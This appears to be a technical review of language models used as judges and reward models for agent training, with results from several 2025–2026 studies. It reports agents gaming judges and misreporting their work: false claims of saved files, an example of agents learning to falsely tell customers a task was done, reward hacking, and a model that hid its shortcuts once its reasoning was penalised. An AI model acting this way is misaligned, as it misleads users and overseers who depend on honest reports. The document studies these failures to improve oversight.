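In one case, an agent had to identify a disease and save the name in a file. It wrote what looked like a command to save the right answer but created no file, and the judge still gave full credit. In another, the agent had to find unusual values in a table and replied that there were none. The scoring guide contained the two correct values, and the judge attributed them to the agent and marked its answer correct. Giving a judge the reference solution therefore risks this kind of misattribution, as well as biasing the judge towards one route.

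The 143 scores are 3.5% of those in which the judge took part. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the positive scores that the rules didn't flag, or lower, if Claude rejected some that the agents deserved. The audit looked only for undeserved credit, so it doesn't estimate how often the judge rejected good work.

The rate of unsupported scores depends heavily on the agent. Unsupported scores occurred in 4.6% of about 2,700 runs by local agents and 0.3% of about 6,500 runs by the others. These run totals are estimated from the number of tasks each model attempted. The local agents were weaker on average and had a tight limit on how much text they could process. A developer who trains a small agent is likely to see more of these errors than one who uses the same judge on a leading model.

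### Models that agree with each other

When experts are unavailable, researchers often have a second model label the same data and report how well the two agree. Huang and colleagues found that two models labelling steps agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. They report no comparison with human labels, and 22 answers from six runs are too few to establish much.

In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had three models from different families grade agents' answers to medical questions. Each model decided whether an answer met criteria such as giving the right size of effect. The models were unanimous on 87% of 1,772 decisions, with a kappa of 0.83. No physician has graded any of the answers yet, although Gumus has set aside 52 for physicians to grade.

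Models can agree closely with each other and still agree poorly with experts. Suppose an expert correctly labels 20 of 100 steps as bad. Ten of these are easy to recognise, and the other 10 require knowledge that two model judges both lack. Both judges flag the 10 easy ones, and each also flags two good steps that the other does not. The judges agree with each other on 96% of steps, with a kappa of 0.81. Each judge's kappa with the expert is only 0.56, and both miss half of the bad steps.

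Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for real labels in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. They sorted agents' behaviour into 10 groups, 46 actions and 120 detailed categories, and compared labels from people and three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| | Models with each other | Each model with a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
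| 10 groups | 0.69–0.86 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.81 |
| 46 actions | 0.64–0.82 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.44 |
| 120 detailed categories | 0.59–0.76 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.27 |

On the detailed categories, the models agreed with each other far more than with a person. Two people agreed with each other no better than the models agreed with a person, so the models don't seem to be worse than people at this task. The models apparently interpret the vague categories alike, whereas people differ in how they interpret them. The first column alone would make the labels look dependable. The columns come from different samples, though, and the person labelled only 36 passages for the comparison with the models. The labels also describe what the agent was doing, not whether it was right.

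Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. One of Gumus's criteria penalises an answer for citing an irrelevant source. Of the three models used as judges, one applied the penalty to 43% of answers, another to 5% and the third to 1%. The choice of judge changed the agents' ranking, and most of those changes disappeared when Gumus left this criterion out. Such a gap usually means that the criterion is unclear, since a source can be only indirectly relevant. Running a second model is a cheap way to find such problems before asking an expert.

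### Why voting leaves shared mistakes

Voting corrects random mistakes, as noted earlier, but it also makes a judge's usual mistakes more certain. If a judge flags a certain fault with probability *p* on each attempt, the majority of three independent attempts flags it with probability

$$P=p^2(3-2p)$$

If the judge catches a fault only 20% of the time, the majority catches it only 10% of the time.

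*trajectory-judge* tested majority voting by running the 14B step-checking judge three times on every run, with some randomness in its answers. Voting took three times as long as a single pass and found 84% of the faults, compared with 86% for the single pass. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those, none of the three attempts flagged the run, so no voting rule could have caught them. In the other 10, only one attempt flagged the fault, which was short of a majority.

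A developer who wants to miss fewer faults could flag a run if any labelling attempt flags it. This rule would have raised the share of invented promises found from 16% to 36%, and the share of clean runs wrongly flagged from 1% to 2%. But if only 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that were correct would have fallen from 82% to 70%.

Using different models as judges reduces the problem only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose several judges all mislabel the same 10% of steps, and each also mislabels its own random tenth of the rest. One judge is then wrong on 19% of steps. The majority of three is wrong on 12.5%, and adding more judges can't bring that below 10%. The shared errors are also the hardest to notice, because the judges are unanimous on them. A developer who sends disputed steps to an expert should therefore also send some unanimous ones.

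### Judging one's own work

Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the annotator model and the agent belong to the same family. The annotator may favour text that resembles its own, or it may make the same factual error as the agent. Hiding which model produced the run would not prevent a shared error, and it may not prevent favouritism if the annotator recognises its own style. As KC notes, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng documented in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own text. They studied written answers, and there is much less evidence from agent runs.

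In *Grounded but Not Immune*, false hints misled Sonnet 4.6 less often than Opus 4.7 on two programming datasets whose runs Sonnet 4.6 had produced. The paper calls this consistent with self-preference but didn't test for it. Another possible explanation is that these runs were easier for Sonnet to check. If Sonnet favoured its own work, false hints of failure should mislead it less often than Opus, but false hints of success should mislead it at least as often.

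Self-preference could also have contributed to some of the failures described above. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge that missed 7 of 13 real early stops was assessing runs by the same model, but the misleading replies explain the misses at least as well. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the judge and 10 of the 12 local agents belonged to the Qwen family. But most of the unsupported scores went to agents that had got stuck in a loop, so the agents' weakness is the simpler explanation.

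Planted errors could settle, with fairly little work, whether judges treat runs by their own model differently. A developer would collect correct runs of the same tasks by several models, plant the same faults in all of them, and compare how each judge's labels change between the original and altered versions. If a Claude judge caught invented promises in GPT's runs but missed them in Claude's, and a GPT judge did the opposite, the cause would have to be the match between judge and agent, since both judges would have read the same runs.

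## Whether training on model-written labels works

A judge that misses some errors may still write labels good enough for training, because a model trained on thousands of labels can average out some of the mistakes. Researchers can test this by comparing a model trained on the judge's labels with one trained on labels from a different source. The fullest such comparison is in mathematics and dates from January 2025, so its judge was far weaker than today's.

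### Three sources of labels for mathematics

Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, trained three small process reward models that differed mainly in their labels. They trained the first on 860,000 solutions labelled with rollouts, the second on the same solutions with steps judged by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the third on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human labels.

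One test of the reward models was ProcessBench, in which a model has to identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, rather than of precision and recall. In a separate test, each reward model picked the solution it rated highest out of eight for a problem, and the score was the share of picks with the right final answer.

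| Source of the labels | First error found in faulty solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 31% | 65% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 31% | 97% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 42% | 90% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first three columns of figures are averages over four sets of problems. Training on human labels produced the best error finder, with less than a third as much data. The model trained on the judge's labels scored six points higher than the one trained on labels from rollouts, almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms.

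Which labels do better depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, the rollout labels did better than the judge's, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9. On one set of olympiad problems, they did much worse, with 19.4 against 39.4. This is probably because a model continuing from a correct step nearly always solves an easy problem, so a failure suggests that the step was wrong. On a hard problem, the model often fails even after a correct step, and the step is then labelled as wrong.

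The judge's labels instead missed many errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on ProcessBench, it found the first error in 46% of faulty solutions and accepted 93% of correct ones. The small model trained on its labels found the first error in 31% of faulty solutions and accepted 97% of correct ones. A much smaller model will usually do worse than its teacher, but this one did so by accepting even more faulty solutions.

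The comparison between the judge and the rollouts is fair because both labelled the same solutions. The comparison with people is less clear because PRM800K covers different problems, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately filled it with convincing wrong solutions. Part of the ten-point gap between human and model labels may come from these better examples rather than better labels. People and the judge would have to label the same solutions to separate the two effects.

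### Why the order reversed

In the best-of-eight test, the reward model trained on rollouts did best and the one trained on human labels did worst. This test counts only the final answer, and models often reach a right answer through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right answers by hand and found faulty steps more often on harder problems.

A strict step checker is at a disadvantage in a test that scores only the final answer. Suppose one solution makes two sign errors that cancel out, and another makes a single error in its last line. The step checker scores the second higher because it has fewer wrong steps, but only the first reaches the right answer. Rollout labels don't have this disadvantage because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

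The same property makes them poor at finding faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a Qwen model trained on an older set of rollout labels found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. Several published reward models seem to have learned to score the answer instead of the steps. Of those Zhang and colleagues examined, four gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

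The reversal is also small. The three reward models scored within one point of each other, and all did worse than a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer any of the three kinds of label. It is more useful for an agent developer to know that a reward model can score well on task success while accepting every refund issued without the customer's confirmation.

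### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Judges and rollouts tend to fail for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues combined them in a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if both methods located the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A reward model trained on those solutions found errors much better than one trained on the rollout labels for all the solutions, but only about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all of them.

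Zhang and colleagues then started from 3 million samples, and the filter kept half. Their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter one scored 78.3. The judge that had helped label the smaller model's data scored lower than that model, at 61.2. A model can therefore outperform its annotator if a second source of evidence removes enough of the annotator's mistakes.

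Before filtering, yes-or-no labels for steps worked about as well as labels giving the share of continuations that succeeded, but after filtering, yes-or-no labels were clearly better. The rule described earlier, which labels a step "yes" if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, beat every stricter rule.

The consensus filter would be harder to use for agents, partly because rollouts take more resources there. Rollouts can also label a step as correct when it breaks a rule that doesn't affect the outcome, such as issuing a refund without confirmation. If the judge labels that step as an error, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the run, along with the judge's correct label. If the judge misses the error too, the methods agree and the filter keeps the wrong label.

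Judges have improved a great deal since the 2025 results, which limits what those results imply for current practice. Even in the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt, well above every trained reward model. The result for Qwen2.5-72B is therefore closer to a lower limit on what model-written labels can achieve.

Researchers have also found better ways to train on unreliable labels. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined how rollout labels go wrong. A weak model may fail after a correct step, which puts the first error too early, while a strong one may repair a mistake, which puts it too late. For steps close to the supposed error, they adjust the label by the model's success rate on the whole problem:

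$$\hat y_t=\min\left(\frac{c_t}{s},\,1\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of continuations from step *t* that succeed, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed from the beginning. If a model solves the problem half the time and succeeds in 40% of continuations from a step, the step's label is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Changes like this, together with a rule for choosing which solutions to label, raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. With enough of these labels, Ding and colleagues' reward models did better than one trained on PRM800K. The training method therefore probably caused some of the weakness of rollout labels in the Qwen comparison.

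### Choosing which agent runs to imitate

*ClawTrack* offers a more recent test, this time with agents. Its grader, Claude Opus 4.8, gives each turn four scores between 0 and 1, for goal alignment ($g$), efficiency ($e$), use of information ($i$) and verification of results ($v$). It combines them as

$$s_t=g_t\,(0.4\,e_t+0.4\,i_t+0.2\,v_t)$$

and the run's process score is the average over all turns. Goal alignment multiplies the rest, so a turn that pursues the wrong goal scores close to zero however efficient it is.

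In one example, an agent has to find a university experiment paper and calculate the volume of a fish bag from the dimensions in the paper. On its third turn, the agent opens an irrelevant page and gets 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for verification. The turn's score is 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10), or 0.066. The other five turns score between 0.63 and 0.94, and the whole run gets 0.662. The agent's final answer is right, so an outcome label would not show that it opened an irrelevant page.

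Three professionals scored 50 turns to check the grader. Its kappa with their average score was 0.851, and their kappa with each other was 0.874. Agreement was lowest on verification, at 0.829. Comparing the grader with an average slightly favours it, as explained earlier. The check also doesn't directly cover the training labels, because the 50 turns came from ClawTrack's own tasks, while the runs later used for training came from three other benchmarks, with new rubrics written by a model.

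Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 produced about 20,000 runs. About 7,200 had the right outcome and a process score of at least 0.65, and the 5,000 of these with the highest scores formed the selected set. The comparison set was 5,000 runs drawn at random from all those with the right outcome. Three Qwen3 models were trained to imitate the runs, with a separate copy of each model trained on each set. Each cell of the table gives results for the untrained model, the copy trained on random correct runs and the copy trained on selected runs.

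| | Pass@3 | Task score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26 / 34 / 44 | 0.285 / 0.326 / 0.410 | 0.202 / 0.247 / 0.372 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44 / 57 / 73 | 0.439 / 0.479 / 0.569 | 0.311 / 0.363 / 0.517 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52 / 67 / 86 | 0.505 / 0.551 / 0.637 | 0.348 / 0.407 / 0.569 |

Pass@3 counts the tasks that a model passed in at least one of three attempts. The figures are probably numbers of tasks out of 229, since reading them as percentages would put a small Qwen model, at 86%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 76.4%. If so, selection raised the 30B model's pass rate from 25% to 32%. This gap is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. This result alone would be weak evidence, but all three models improved.

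**Part of the gain may come from using the same grader for training and testing.** To pass a task, a model needs a task score of at least 0.75 and a process score of at least 0.60. Claude Opus 4.8 gives the process scores both when selecting the training runs and when testing the trained models, so the selected runs teach a model to work in the ways it scores highly. Some of these are presumably good practice, but others may be style, such as announcing a check before answering. Either could turn a narrow fail into a pass.

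The task score is better evidence because it measures results, although a model's judgement contributes to it too. Selection raised the task score by 0.084 to 0.090 over training on random correct runs, which it would not have done if it had taught only style. Training on random correct runs had raised the untrained models' scores by only 0.040 to 0.046, so selection roughly tripled the benefit of training. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the pass counts probably exaggerate it, because the process score rose by even more, 0.125 to 0.162. Counting passes by the task score alone would show how much they exaggerate it.

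It is also unclear which property of the selected runs helped. An average over turns favours runs without detours, so the selection may have favoured short runs or easy tasks. It may also have favoured runs by Claude Opus 4.7, a relative of the grader. To test these explanations, a developer could match the two sets by task, length and source model, or try a simple rule such as "keep the shortest correct run". The grader would have to beat that rule to justify the extra text it processes, which is about 21% of what the agents had to read.

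### Reward models for web agents

A web agent can't always finish a task several times and keep the best run, because an agent that makes eight attempts at booking a flight may buy eight tickets. Developers therefore want a reward model that can rate an action before the agent carries it out.

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge web agents' steps, mostly using human demonstrations. After three hours of training, annotators completed 851 web tasks, and reviewers discarded 15% of the annotated data. The annotators' 9,473 actions count as good. Several models then proposed actions at the same points, and the 30,960 proposals that differed from the human's action count as bad.

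The weakness of this method is that a different action may be just as good. For instance, a person might click on a search box before typing, while a model types into it directly. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove such cases but acknowledge that the rules can't catch all of them. People reviewed the good actions in the training data, but Kim and colleagues checked the bad ones by hand only for their test set. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task, and Web-Shepherd rates an action by how far it advances the items on such a list. An item counts fully if it is done and half if it is in progress.

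Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, which proposed up to five actions at each step. The agent completed 57 of 165 tasks when it took the action Web-Shepherd rated highest, compared with 39 without ratings. When GPT-4o-mini rated the actions itself, using a checklist, the agent completed only 40. With the stronger GPT-4o as the agent, GPT-4o-mini's ratings lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%, while Web-Shepherd's raised it to 39.4%. These models are old, but the result shows that guidance from a weak judge can be worse than none.

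Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, argue that checklist-based reward models fail when a page's layout or wording changes, and often approve actions that only look right. Their reward model, WebArbiter, compares possible actions, writes out its reasoning and then selects one as best.

WebArbiter is trained in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a stronger teacher's reasoning from 9,642 examples, according to the *WebArbiter* data release. It then trains on 18,921 pairs of actions and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label for the better action. This second stage is meant to correct biases the model picked up from the teacher. For example, if the teacher tends to choose confident-sounding actions, the model learns to do the same, and the second stage penalises this whenever it leads to the wrong choice.

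The correction works only if the labels in the second stage are more reliable than the teacher. If they came from a model with the same preference, the second stage would reinforce the bias. Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark's annotations as high-quality, but they don't report a check by experts in their summary. On that benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points at choosing the better action. A web agent guided by WebArbiter did up to 7.2 points better than with the best earlier reward model. The second result is more convincing because it depends on whether the agent completes its tasks, not on the preference labels.

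### Step labels as rewards

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on model-written labels. Its "expert" annotator is the language model Kimi K3, which labelled 34,188 steps from 1,776 runs on a computer desktop. For each step, the model judged whether the agent's reasoning, action and result were consistent with one another and whether the action helped to complete the task. It also wrote advice on what to do and what to avoid. It labelled 40.1% of the steps correct. The paper reports no human check of these labels.

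In the one run the paper prints with its labels, the labels seem to be attached to the wrong steps, so a check would have been worthwhile. The agent has to turn on automatic saving every three minutes, but it never ticks the box that activates the setting. It types "3" into a disabled field and then declares success. The label for declaring success is positive, and the advice next to it is about how to fill in the field. The warning against declaring success too early appears two steps before, where the agent types the number.

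The mix-up may affect only the printed example. Du and colleagues trained a small model, which they call the analyser, to reproduce Kimi's labels, and it matched 85.3% of Kimi's verdicts on 341 steps held back from training. That would be hard to achieve if most of the labels were misplaced. However, this figure measures agreement with Kimi, not accuracy. If Kimi were right on 90% of steps and the analyser differed from it at random, the analyser would be right on about 78%.

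During reinforcement learning, the analyser reads the screen before and after each action, then writes a score and advice. The training program calculates how likely the agent's words would have been if the agent had read the advice first. It then makes the agent more likely to use words that fit the advice and less likely to use the others. Used alone, the advice would have discouraged over 80% of the words in steps that the analyser considered correct, so Du and colleagues use the score to decide how much each change should count.

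| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 37.9% |
| Outcome reward plus the analyser's scores | 37.4% |
| Outcome reward plus advice, without the score as a control | 36.6% |
| ComputerSD (outcome reward plus advice, controlled by the score) | 39.8% |

Simply adding the step scores to the outcome reward did not help. One possible reason is that the scores were summed over all steps, so a long run of approved steps could outweigh failure at the task. The full method beat outcome rewards by 1.9 points, or about seven of 361 tasks, which could be chance. With a second agent, already specialised in computer use, it gained 4.1 points.

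In both cases the gain was largest on types of task the agents had not trained on. The first agent completed 27.5% of these tasks when trained with ComputerSD, compared with 21.6% when trained with outcome rewards alone. On the tasks it had trained on, it did slightly worse with ComputerSD. The agent may therefore have learned habits from the step labels that carry over to new tasks, such as checking that a setting has changed.

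None of these agent projects trained the same model once on expert labels and once on model-written labels for the same steps. They are fairly good evidence that model-written labels can improve an agent, but they don't show how much better the agent would have been with expert labels.

### Random and systematic errors

How much wrong labels harm training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge gives +1 to steps it accepts and −1 to steps it rejects, and mislabels a random 20% of both good and bad steps. Good steps then receive 0.6 on average and bad ones −0.6. The agent still gets a higher reward for good steps, so it can learn the right behaviour, but it needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples. With too few, it may memorise the wrong labels, which Ding and colleagues describe as a common problem with rollout data.

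More data doesn't remove systematic errors. The step-checking judge in the refund tests caught only 18% of invented promises. Suppose an agent can either try to cancel a subscription, which works 30% of the time, or just tell the customer it has done so, and that it gets +1 when the judge labels its step good and −1 when the judge labels it bad. If the judge labels every real attempt correctly but catches only 18% of the false claims, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for an attempt and 0.82 − 0.18 = +0.64 for a false claim. The agent will learn to make the false claim, and further training with the same judge will make it do so more reliably.

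The same labels can therefore be safe for one use and harmful for another. If 2% of the steps in a set of accepted runs contain a false claim, an agent that imitates those runs will probably make false claims in about 2% of its steps. Using a judge to choose the best of several proposed actions raises the risk. If 2% of the agent's proposals are false claims and the judge always ranks them first, the agent will make a false claim in 10% of its steps when there are five proposals to choose from and in 64% when there are fifty. Reinforcement learning raises the risk further, because the agent also learns to propose rewarded actions more often.

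In practice, most label errors are somewhere in between. The judge in the Qwen comparison was generally lenient, which mainly weakened the signal. Web-Shepherd's labels penalise valid actions that the demonstrator did not choose, so an agent might avoid those actions without any gain. The worst errors reward a wrong action more than an honest attempt.

### When an agent is optimised against its labels

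Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, found that training an agent for too long against a process reward model can lower its success rate. His system is also called AgentPRM but is separate from the one by Xi and colleagues. It trained a small Llama model to do household tasks in a text game, with labels from rollouts and not from a judge. With a reward model based on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate rose to 82%, then fell to 70% as training continued, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

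This is reward hacking, and it happened without a biased annotator. Rollout labels are based directly on whether the agent succeeds, but the reward model had been trained only on runs by an earlier version of the agent. As the agent changed, it reached situations where the model's scores were no longer accurate, and training then favoured actions whose scores were too high. A reward model trained on a judge's labels has the same problem, and it also picks up the judge's mistakes.

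Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit one of them. Instead, all their scores rose together. As with judges that share mistakes, the models' agreement was not evidence that the scores were right. The decline showed only in the success rate, so a developer who rewards an agent for its steps still needs an independent check of the outcome.

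Kim and colleagues looked for signs of the same weakness in Web-Shepherd, using a different method. They found that runs with higher final scores were more likely to have succeeded, and concluded that Web-Shepherd is less vulnerable to this kind of exploitation than GPT-4o-mini. But those runs came from an agent that had never trained against Web-Shepherd. Choudhury's reward model would probably have passed the same test early in training, when success and scores were rising together. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, so nobody has tested whether higher scores would still go with success once an agent trains against Web-Shepherd.

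Choudhury got better results by replacing the reward model after each round of training. He collected new runs from the improved agent and trained a new reward model on them, while a penalty kept the agent from changing too much from its previous version. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. A developer who uses a judge can do the same by having it label new runs. This keeps the labels relevant to the agent's current behavior, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

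Another precaution is to give the labels little weight. In ComputerSD, the part of the training signal that depends on the analyser has a weight of 0.01. When Du and colleagues raised the weight to 0.1, the share of completed tasks fell from 39.8% to 35.6%, lower than with outcome rewards alone. They attribute the drop to unstable training, not to wrong labels, but also warn that systematic errors by the analyser could still bias the agent.

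**Training on labels that depend on an agent's written reasoning also risks teaching the agent to stop mentioning its shortcuts.** *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

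This makes it harder to decide whether a judge should read the agent's reasoning, which is otherwise useful evidence. Once the resulting labels are used as rewards, that evidence may disappear from later runs, and the judge's measured error rate could fall while the agent's behaviour stays the same or gets worse. It is probably safer to base rewards on actions and their results, and to use labels that depend on the reasoning only for monitoring.

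## Checking a large set of labels with a small expert sample

A developer can check its own labels directly by having experts label a small part of the same steps. Agreement figures from other projects can't replace this check, because agreement varies with the task, the question and the agent. A few hundred expert labels can give a fair estimate of how many of 100,000 steps are wrong, provided that the developer draws the sample well and the experts judge independently of the model.

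### Drawing the sample

Experts should usually label whole runs instead of scattered steps. To judge step 30, an expert has to read the 29 steps before it, so labelling those too adds little work. Some labels, such as the position of the first error, also make sense only for a full run. Steps in the same run aren't independent, so fifty short runs make a better sample than ten long ones with the same total number of steps.

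*SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes a check of this kind on 50 runs with about 1,250 steps, spread roughly evenly over three benchmarks. Two experts used the judge's rubric but saw neither its labels nor which method had produced each run. They agreed on 90% of the steps. On the other 10%, the researchers compared the judge with each expert separately and averaged the results. With only two possible labels, a judge always matches exactly one of two experts who disagree, so it scores 50% on those steps. Even a perfect judge could therefore reach only 95% on this measure.

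A random sample may contain very few examples of rare labels, so it helps to over-sample them. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, calls for 60 runs that cover six domains, both outcomes and every level of the scores. Two experts label each run independently and quote the message or tool result behind each label. A third expert settles disputes after reading both explanations. Sixty runs is about ten per domain, which is enough to notice if the judge fails badly in one domain, but not to measure its agreement with the experts there precisely. If the judge matched the experts on all ten, its true agreement in that domain could still be as low as 74%.

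Over-sampling some runs distorts the totals unless the developer weights the sampled runs to correct for it. If runs with a rejected step have a 1 in 50 chance of selection and all others have a 1 in 200 chance, each sampled run with a rejected step should count 50 times and every other sampled run 200 times. The developer can select runs based on the model's labels or the tools the agent used, but not on the experts' labels, which don't exist yet.

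*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on training models for legal and tax work, recommends matching experts to the narrow specialty, since a good cardiologist may be a poor judge of an oncology task. The experts first label a small practice batch full of difficult cases, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. They then label the full sample independently and discuss only the steps on which they differ, with a neutral expert to break deadlocks. The practice batch must stay out of the final estimate because it is not a random sample. *Thomson* also suggests using the experts' disagreements to improve the judge's criteria. That is sensible, but the improved judge must then be checked on a fresh sample, since its instructions now reflect the old one.

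### Estimating the true share of bad steps

Suppose a model marked 12% of 100,000 steps as wrong. Experts then label a random 500 of them and mark 15% as wrong, while the model had marked only 11% of the same 500. The model's 12% is probably too low, because it marked fewer of the sampled steps as wrong than the experts did. The experts' 15% may be slightly low too, because the sample seems to contain a smaller share of bad steps than the full set.

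Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their estimate is the model's average over all steps plus the average difference between expert and model on the sample:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)=0.12+(0.15-0.11)=0.16$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the model marks a step as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, $y$ is the expert's label in the same form, $N$ is the number of steps with only a model label, and $n$ is the size of the expert sample. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Its variance is

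$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

With 100,000 model labels, the second term is close to zero, so the precision depends almost entirely on the first term, which depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. The percentages above don't determine how often they disagree, so suppose the 500 steps divide as follows.

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: not wrong | Total |
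|---|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model: not wrong | 35 | 410 | 445 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

The model and the experts disagree on 50 steps, or 10%. The variance of the difference between their labels is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.098, which gives a 95% margin of 2.8 percentage points around the 16% estimate. The experts' labels alone would give 15% with a margin of 3.1 points. Adding the model's labels narrows the margin only modestly, even though the model agrees with the experts on 90% of steps.

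Both margins assume that the steps are independent. If the 500 steps came from about 59 whole runs, with the correlation of 0.3 within runs assumed in earlier examples, the margin of 2.8 points would grow to about 5 points.

A model that labels poorly can make the estimate worse. If the model had marked its 11% at random, the margin of error would be 4.2 points, wider than with the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) solves this with a weight that moves the estimate between the corrected figure and the plain expert average. In the example, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 15.6% with a margin of 2.6 points.

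For yes-or-no labels, a simpler calculation gives the same 15.6%. The experts rejected 40 of the 55 steps that the model rejected (73%) and 35 of the 445 that it accepted (7.9%). Applying these rates to the 12,000 steps the model rejected and the 88,000 it accepted gives about 8,700 and 6,900 bad steps, or 15,600 in total.

This version also gives a result for each label, which the developer needs because the labels have different uses. The 73% has a margin of error of 12 points because it comes from only 55 steps. If the experts had labelled 250 rejected and 250 accepted steps, that margin would fall to 5.5 points, but the margin on the total would rise from 2.6 to 3.0 points. The equal split is probably better for a developer who plans to train on rejected steps as negative examples.

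### What the estimate assumes

The sample has to come from the same collection of steps as the total. A sample from last month's agent is of little use for checking labels on this month's, because a retrained agent makes different mistakes. The model's labels must also be independent of the sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a weak model then makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, and that this no longer holds if the developer has used the sample to improve the model. If a developer adjusted the model's prompt until its labels matched the experts' on these 500 steps, there would be almost no difference between them left to correct, however many errors remained in the other steps.

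The method also treats the experts' labels as correct. If the experts and the judge both miss a rule violation, it will also be missing from the corrected estimate.

Another approach uses the judge's two error rates. In the table, the judge finds 40 of 75 bad steps (53%) and rejects 15 of 425 good ones (3.5%). The share of bad steps that would make such a judge reject 12% of all steps is

$$\frac{0.12-0.035}{0.533-0.035}\approx0.17$$

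Unlike the other two results, this one assumes that the error rates are the same in the sample and the full set. If the share of bad steps changes but the judge's behaviour doesn't, the developer can reuse those rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a similar but more elaborate method, with a version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

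**None of these methods repairs the training labels.** In the example, about 6,900 of the 88,000 accepted steps are still bad, and about 3,300 rejected steps were probably fine. The experts' review corrects only 50 of these roughly 10,200 wrong labels. If the developer trains on the accepted steps, they will know that nearly 8% of the examples are bad, but not which ones.

### Why a judge can save only so many expert labels

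The small gain in the example is typical. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can contribute at best. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', a corrected estimate is as precise as one from more expert labels, by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.57 and the factor is 1.48, so 500 expert labels are worth up to about 740. More model labels can't raise that limit, and labelling ten million steps instead of 100,000 would make almost no difference.

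Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, $r^2$ is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. To see why, suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right and the judge agrees with experts on 90%. Out of 1,000 steps, 100 are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes, which can fall on good steps, bad steps or both.

| Judge's 100 mistakes | Bad steps found, of 100 | False alarms | What 500 expert labels are worth |
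|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Half misses, half false alarms | 50 | 50 | 620 |
| All misses | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are wrong, and experts still have to find out which ones. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything and adds no information. All three judges agree with experts equally often, so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate how many expert labels a judge will save.

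The theorem rests on several assumptions, and each suggests a possible way round the limit:

- **The judge is no better than the agent.** More exactly, its agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's own share of good steps. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent has a limit of four instead of two. Saving nine expert labels in ten would require at most a fifth as many mistakes.
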